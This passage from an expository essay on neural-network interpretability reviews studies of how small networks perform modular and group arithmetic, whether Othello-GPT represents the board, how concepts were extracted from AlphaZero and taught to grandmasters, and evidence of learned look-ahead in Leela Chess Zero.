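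The weak spot let Zhong and colleagues test the two accounts, which predict different mistakes. When they kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. When the team gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from one method to the other. Only about a third of their one-layer networks used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not work out how those networks computed the sums.

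Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the values entering each group. In both the "clock" and "pizza" networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they would if the network averaged two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If so, Nanda and colleagues' description of the circles and the final score in their network still holds, but their account of how it multiplies needs revising.

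Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an explanation should include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) accepts that clocks and pizzas differ at a low level but describes both as rough versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. This may be the better description of what the networks have in common, but predicting where a damaged network will fail still requires knowing how they differ.

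### Rival accounts of one network

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. A network trained on this second group receives two reorderings, a and b, and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying them in sequence.

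In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for "a and b combined, then c undone". The trace is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the waves are a special case. In one network, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the directions for the product in the more important set raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

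Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. They concluded that neurons instead check simple facts about where objects end up.

One neuron might detect whether the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5. If the first reordering moves object 1 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place i to place 5, this happens only when i = j. The neuron adds a number for j (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5) to a number for i (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4), and the sum is zero exactly when i = j. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any reordering.

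Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the cancellation, while flipping both should preserve it. Accuracy fell to 0% with one sign flipped and stayed at 100% with both flipped. They also predicted that ReLU was hurting performance, because it discards negative sums and so makes some mismatches look like matches. Replacing it with the absolute value, without retraining, reduced the loss from about two millionths to less than a billionth.

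Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that the second account could not fit and got similar results, so the interventions are weaker evidence for that account than they seem. They argue that both earlier teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In their account, each matrix rearranges a small set of vectors, and the network has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The more common set needs at least 25 neurons, and the other needs at least 100.

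Wu and colleagues also set a stricter standard of proof. They use an explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, then calculate the right answer's margin over the other answers in the copy and the most that the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. Where the margin is larger than that maximum difference, the real network must be correct. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which a good explanation should make faster to compute than testing every input.

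Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks. Their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of those deviated from the account. Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the estimates behind the guarantee may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half the networks they trained, all of which had a single hidden layer.

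### A board inside a language model

Othello-GPT is a more natural comparison for Move 37 because it learned from games without being given the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained this small language model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "A4", with no picture of the board or description of the game. The main training set used games of random legal moves, so the model had to learn which moves were legal, not which were good.

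The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board. They could compute the true board from any list of moves, so they didn't need to label squares by hand. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra layer did well. Because those probes were more flexible, they may have learned to compute the board themselves instead of reading it from the model's representations.

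*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed the doubt by changing the labels. Earlier probes classified discs by colour, but the model represents them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes work well with these labels.

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, even though those two facts determine the colour. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe would need a score um + vt + b that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require u + v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases require u − v + b < 0 and −u + v + b < 0, and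 adding these gives b < 0, which is a contradiction.

The model also uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. When researchers change the activations so that a probe reads a different disc on some square, the predicted moves shift towards those that would be legal on the altered board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) lists several later studies that made such edits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

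Searching without labels worked much less well at first. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT. They could count the missing features only because they already knew what a board looks like. If they had been looking for an unfamiliar idea in a Go program, nobody would have known that 95% of it was missing. Later autoencoders do better, and Cao and colleagues use them to read the board.

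### Does Othello-GPT know the rules?

Being able to read the board accurately from a model's internal representations does not prove that the model understands the game. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others in which a version trained on real championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, even though both led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it also produced mostly illegal games. The version trained on random games did not have the first problem, perhaps because random play is harder to memorise.

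Cao and colleagues studied the random-game version, which gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on, but never more than about 7%. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and moving out of turn.

The team then tried to detect violations without labels. They measured how far the activations shift from one turn to the next, and compared these distances in the few turns before and after each move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure ranks the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 75% in the features of the best autoencoder. This is still too unreliable to catch individual violations. The team has not yet tested whether these changes in the activations influence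 what the model plays.

Other researchers have traced parts of the rules to particular neurons. Jennifer Lin and others found a neuron that responds when a move traps discs and then updates the model's internal board. The title of their 2024 report calls what the model learned "a bag of heuristics". If that is right, Othello-GPT uses many small rules that together work well enough, and it has no equivalent of the five waves.

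### Why these cases are easy

An explanation is much easier to check when a network has few possible inputs. The group networks have only 14,400, so researchers can test an explanation on all of them. Othello has far too many possible games for that, but a few lines of code can produce the correct board for any of them.

The solutions to the arithmetic tasks are also compact and use existing mathematics. Training penalises large weights, so it favours the wave method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Despite these advantages, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and Stander and colleagues found their project "quite challenging". By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, much of the field had moved on to extracting features from language models with billions of parameters. Researchers have also looked for the same circles in how large language models add.

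Some of the methods these toy networks learned were new to people. Chughtai and colleagues said they knew of no earlier description of their matrix algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues said the same of the pizza algorithm. Both teams could recognise what they had found because they knew the relevant mathematics and what every answer should be, whereas a Go player looking for the idea behind Move 37 has no formula for the best move.

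## Can concepts unknown to people be found in AlphaZero and taught?

Chess has no formula for the best move either, but researchers can check an explanation against other evidence. People have recorded and analysed games for centuries, leaving an unusually full account of what humans know. Elo ratings measure the strength of people and programs on the same scale. Programs have outplayed world champions since the 1990s, so some of them plausibly contain ideas people could still learn.

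Much of this work concerns AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained entirely on games it played against itself. Like AlphaGo, it chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, but it uses a single network for both the policy and the value.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

Before anyone looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, researchers checked whether it had learned ones people already knew. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, and for the components that Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess engine, used to evaluate positions. The concepts ranged from whether a side has both bishops to how safe its king is. For each concept, the team trained a separate probe on every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run. They trained the probes on up to 100,000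 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network usually did poorly, so the scores from later in training reflected something AlphaZero had learned.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became readable. Within the trained network, the accuracy of reading them typically rose over the first ten of its 20 or so blocks of layers and then levelled off. The team also tried to reproduce the network's estimate of who would win using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. By 128,000 steps, the best-fitting piece values were close to those beginners learn. Material mattered first, and mobility and king safety became more important later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between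 successive versions of the network and saw a similar order.

AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players, though. It began by giving every first move about the same probability and gradually narrowed its choice. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the range of first moves they played widened over five centuries.

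Some results fitted human concepts less neatly. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. The probe for Stockfish's overall score also made some large errors. In all 12 cases where it favoured White far too much, Black's queen could be captured during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had already accounted for the capture, which Stockfish handles in its search. This was an early hint of look-ahead, which other researchers later studied in Leela Chess Zero.

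These results concern presence. The team did not change the activations to see whether AlphaZero's moves would change.

### Search before network in the game of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite edges. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined an AlphaZero-style program that another researcher had trained on a 9-by-9 board. The paper tested nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

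The team combined probes with tests of behaviour. They controlled for what the probes could learn without the board's geometry by rearranging the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry. Most of the behavioural tests used boards on which the program would win if it used the pattern and lose if it did not. The team ran both kinds of test on 21 versions of the program saved during training.

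The full program, with its search, began to pass the behavioural tests before the policy network could pass them alone and before the probes began to improve. This fits AlphaZero's training, which pushes the network to imitate the moves that the search chooses. A concept can therefore guide the program's play before anyone can read it from the network, which is another reason to study the search and the network together.

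Patterns were easiest to read in the final layers when they would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when they would only help later. The program was also surprisingly weak on "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training it still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests, presumably because doing so rarely made it lose. So a very strong program can poorly represent a concept that is correct and useful to people. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether errors in a representation led to errors in play.

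### Weaker readings in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65% (guessing would give 50%).

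The team also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are of little use. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers hold "alien" representations and that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the evidence doesn't establish either conclusion. The last layers only have to provide what the model needs to rate a move, so they may discard general facts about the position or store them in a form the probes don't detect. A probe trained on ordinary positions may also have learned features peculiar to those positions, which could explain the Chess960 results even if the model's representation of the concept is sound.

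### What the probes left unexplained

All three studies began with a list of known concepts, so their probes could not find new ones. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy levelled off about halfway through the network, so McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later blocks were either selecting moves or computing things outside their list. They also tried a method that splits activations into parts without labels, but they could not explain most of the parts it found in the later layers.

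### From a search tree to a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for ideas that people might lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* is the journal version of their 2023 paper. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume it corresponds to a direction in the activations. They had no labels, so they used AlphaZero's own choices instead.

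They first selected positions that were likely to require advanced knowledge. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker, and kept the positions where the two policies disagreed on the best move. The differences between the versions in those positions come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the team took the line that AlphaZero's search rated best and compared it with worse lines from the same search. If a plan aims at something, such as more active pieces, then positions along the chosen line should show more of it than positions along the rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

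minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here h⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, h⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v. Keeping this sum small forces most entries to zero, which the team uses to try to isolate a single idea rather than a mixture. As written, the formula has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. A working version has to exclude that solution, for instance by requiring a minimum gap.

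An invented example with three activations and a minimum gap of 1 shows how the constraints narrow down the answer:

| Comparison | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 moves | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After 4 moves | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| After 4 moves, another worse line | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (0, −1, 0) |

For the first two comparisons, the smallest solution, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 in both. It fails on the third, where the first activation is the same in both lines. The smallest vector that satisfies all three is (0.5, −1, 0), with gaps of 1, 2 and 1. The vector (0, −1, −1) also satisfies them, but its absolute values sum to 2 instead of 1.5. The third comparison shows that the plan also involves keeping the second activation low.

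Schut and colleagues deliberately added comparisons between the chosen line and worse lines that branch off from it at different points. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those may be arbitrary.

The team first tested the method on known concepts. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis that includes the project, reports the share of constraints that held on positions the method had not used. For vectors in layer 19, the last block of the network's main body, 99% held for concepts about pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for components of Stockfish's evaluation. When the team added known concept vectors to the activations, AlphaZero chose more moves that fitted the concept. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the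 method's vectors in general, but not that it uses any particular new concept.

### Can another network learn the concept?

The search for vectors produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to another network.

For each vector they collected "prototypes", further positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same constraints. The student had to be able to play chess but lack the concept, so they used the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the final version in less than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest.

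To test whether students improved just because they were copying a much stronger player, the team trained other students to copy the final version's moves in random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, students trained on a concept's prototypes got better at that concept faster than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that AlphaZero needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

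The students trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions. So the prototypes were better teaching material in general, and some of what the students learned from them can't have been specific to the concept. The control shows that an arbitrary set of AlphaZero's moves wouldn't have worked as well, but it doesn't show that the students improved only because they learned the concept.

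### Is the concept missing from human play?

A concept that is new to an earlier version of AlphaZero may already be familiar to people. To look for where concepts new to people might be, Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the same network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it.

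| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games in layer 19 and 227 more in layer 23, so the team looked for concepts there. At the input, the human games span slightly more directions, so the difference does not come from greater variety in AlphaZero's raw positions.

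The team then gave each vector a novelty score. They reduced each set of activations to a list of basic directions, rebuilt the vector from the first k directions on each list, and compared the errors:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the first direction from human games is (1, 0), and the first from AlphaZero's games is (0.8, 0.6). The closest match to the vector along the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64, and the closest match along AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.08, so the score is 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

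Both measures are indirect, and neither can establish that no grandmaster has the idea. They show that AlphaZero's games vary along directions that human games use less, but a program with an eccentric style would also reach positions that people rarely reach. The network also learned from games like AlphaZero's, so its activations might well distinguish those positions more finely. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any advanced idea resembles a known one when people put it into words.

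### Four grandmasters

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total.

In the first phase, the players tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The players never saw a name or description of any concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, apparently counting the first set twice.

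| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's result differs between versions. In 2023, Schut and colleagues reported a rise from 38% to 44%, and 44% would be 7 of 16. The journal article has 7 of 15 but still prints a gain of 6 percentage points, although its counts give 9.

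Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but 0.12 is too small to fit their breakdown. With a total gain of 11 puzzles, the results vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. That gives the smallest possible standard error, about 0.32. The gain is still at least suggestive, but it is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

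### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

The article's main example comes from a concept on which one grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which moves a bishop to e3 and follows the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead, and its line continues 9...h6 10.Be3. The bishop is now on the square the grandmaster chose, and it is again Black's turn. The only difference is that Black's h-pawn has moved forward one square.

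Provoking a small weakness like this is a familiar idea. What follows is much less familiar:

10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

White has given up the queen, conventionally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six together. White gets no immediate checkmate in return and continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If that pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. So the purpose of the ninth move becomes clear only several moves later, in a line that most players would reject as soon as they saw that it cost the queen.

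In a quite different puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet 21.Qd2, and in one continuation it sacrifices the b-pawn, even though White's king stands behind it on b1. The grandmaster called 21.Qd2 useful but the plan to advance the b-pawn "not natural".

One puzzle involves a retreating bishop and the other a pawn sacrifice in front of the king, and Schut and colleagues admit that the common element is "perhaps not immediately clear". They suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both of which fit the two puzzles. But these descriptions came after the fact, and nobody used the written description to predict AlphaZero's move in a new position.

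The 2023 version also discusses a concept that its player did not learn. The examples include the pawn moves 33.g4 and 18.a4, on opposite sides of the board. Players who studied AlphaZero's games by hand had already noticed how often it made moves like a4 and h4. But a player can know that such moves exist without knowing when to make one, and a learner who sees only a few solved examples has to work out which features of the position matter.

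Most of the examples seem to fit the second of the three sources of superhuman ability, new reasoning over ideas people already have. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar elements in ways that go against human principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

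### How much of the improvement was learning?

The scores on the new puzzles are the best evidence that the players learned something, because the players could not have solved these puzzles by remembering AlphaZero's moves from the second phase. Ordinary puzzle practice also should not have made much difference in so short a time, since the players were already extremely strong. All four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

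Luck could still have greatly affected the individual results, because there were only four puzzles per concept in each phase. Suppose three of a concept's eight puzzles are easy enough for any grandmaster and the other five are too hard. Three can't divide evenly between the phases, so a player who learned nothing would appear to improve half the time and get worse the other half. Random allocation makes such errors cancel out on average, but there were only 13 concepts to average over.

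The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero made a strange-looking move, a player might have started to look for strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues discuss this possibility, but argue that players this strong already search for unobvious ideas and so are harder to influence. They may be right, but the student networks also improved on positions unrelated to the concept they had studied, which gives some reason for concern. Nobody tested the grandmasters on concepts they had not studied, so we can't tell whether they too improved in general. A second group of players could have spent the same time studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as the control students did.

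Another difficulty is that the grandmaster study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so matching it is usually a good sign, but a position may have more than one good move. McGrath and colleagues found a clear case in a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, where Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. They trained AlphaZero four times from different starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave about the same probability to the other reply. A player who learned to agree with one of these networks would have learned only which reply that network favours. The positions in the grandmaster study may be more clear-cut, but we can't tell from the scores alone. The study also didn't measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

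Finally, Schut and colleagues deliberately tested the concepts without first stating them in words, because a description in familiar terms might have distorted an unfamiliar idea. Been Kim, a co-author, has argued elsewhere that people may need new language for what machines have learned. The drawback is that a correct answer doesn't reveal what the player understood. Two players could choose the same move for different reasons, and neither reason has to correspond to the vector in AlphaZero's network.

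Of the four tests of recovery, the study does best on presence, because its vectors separate the lines AlphaZero chose from those it rejected in positions the method had not used. Its evidence on teaching is encouraging but weak, and Schut and colleagues say it should count only as a proof of concept. For the new concepts, they report no intervention on AlphaZero's activations and no written account that predicts its moves.

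### Later work

Schut also examined the assumptions behind concept vectors in experiments on image classifiers. In one experiment with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the more often red and triangles appeared together in the data, the more closely the vectors for the two concepts aligned. In one version, redness then appeared to matter for a category defined only by stripes and triangles. Vectors could also depend on where in the picture a pattern appeared, and could have different effects in different layers. The method for AlphaZero finds its vectors differently, but it could well have similar problems. If two ideas usually occur together in AlphaZero's plans, a single vector may represent both, even if the solution is sparse.

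Other researchers have reused part of the method. Lomasov and colleagues applied the same kind of sparse vector to their chess transformer, where it was more accurate than their two other probes for all six concepts. They were looking for known concepts with labelled examples, so their result supports the step that finds a vector, but not the claim that new concepts can be found and taught.

Repeating the whole study would be difficult because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the team withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons. Researchers could try the search for vectors on Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. The human part doesn't require access to a network, because the team published all the prototypes it used with the grandmasters. Anyone could give these to more strong players and add the control group the study lacked.

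## Can the reasoning behind a single move be traced?

Each concept vector found in AlphaZero describes what many of its plans have in common, but not how the network chooses a particular move. Most attempts to trace a single move use Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), a program modelled on AlphaZero, because anyone can download it and record what happens inside it.

Leela normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, but its policy network is strong without search. A bot that uses only the policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The version that researchers have studied most is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move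 information between squares. Each head sets how much information every square takes from every other square. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

Training pushes this network to predict, in a single pass, which move a search would choose. It could do so with rules of thumb about the current position, or it could use look-ahead, computing future moves itself.

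### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for look-ahead in positions that rules of thumb are unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network (390,000 parameters) gave any of the player's moves in that line more than 10% probability. To keep lines that were nearly forced, they also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50% and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

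In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move. Since the network scores moves by their squares, h4 is a natural place to look for that information.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, for which they needed a second position with a subtle but decisive difference. They tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that ruined the winning move according to the full network but hardly affected the small network's preferences. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect by the fall in the log odds of the winning move:

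log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers and the square of the immediate move (g6) in the late ones, as one would expect. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

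The information must get from h4 to g6 before the network can use it to score the knight move, and the team found that head 12 of layer 12 carries it. In that head, they set to zero the single number that controls how strongly g6 draws on h4 (or the corresponding squares in other puzzles). In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

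Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The team counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the player's next move was with a rook, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and did the same for knights and bishops. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for the wrong kind of piece made little difference.

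Finally, they trained a probe to identify the square of the player's following move from the network's activations, given the square of the immediate move. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Some of these results could be explained without look-ahead. The square h4 might matter because it is already a weak point in Black's position, and a probe can read information that the network never uses. But the probe and the patching concern the same square, and cutting the link from that square to the immediate move damages the network's choice. The rook heads are the hardest to explain without look-ahead, because the network depends on what a rook on h4 would attack even though no rook stands there in the position it receives.

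The filtering limits how far the conclusion generalizes. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the rest of the selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they don't claim to know the network's algorithm or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

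### How far ahead does it look?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to lines of seven half-moves, which end with the player's fourth move. Patching the square of the player's third move affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. Probes could detect the fourth move, but only with low accuracy, so seven half-moves is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

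The mechanism depends on the kind of position. The head identified by Jenner and colleagues matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer plays a similar role in longer lines without checkmate. The first head also seems to respond to the same pattern of squares at the start of a line and two half-moves later, so the network may have learned a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each depth.

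Cruz then examined 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly evenly split between two good moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests the network compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

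In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tested whether look-ahead determines which moves Leela plays. They had to adapt the logit lens because Leela rescales its activations after every layer. They switched off everything the later layers add but kept the rescaling, then passed all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives a full set of move probabilities at every depth.

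The team let these intermediate policies play one another. The policies' Elo ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 at layer 10 and 2,268 for the complete network. In one puzzle, the top choice went from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks and a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. The network also has the information it needs to recognise the better move, since in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it estimates that the player's winning chances are higher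 after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these puzzles. The square of the player's next move was unusually important, and cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Probes identified the next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. So the network had computed the winning line, but a later step overrode it. In 63.4% of cases, the winning move still ranked first just before the final MLP layer.

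What overrides it? The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with terms from Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety:

preference = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Here π(m) is a layer's probability for the move m, and c is the Stockfish term. Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Across real positions, late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, while earlier layers favoured attack.

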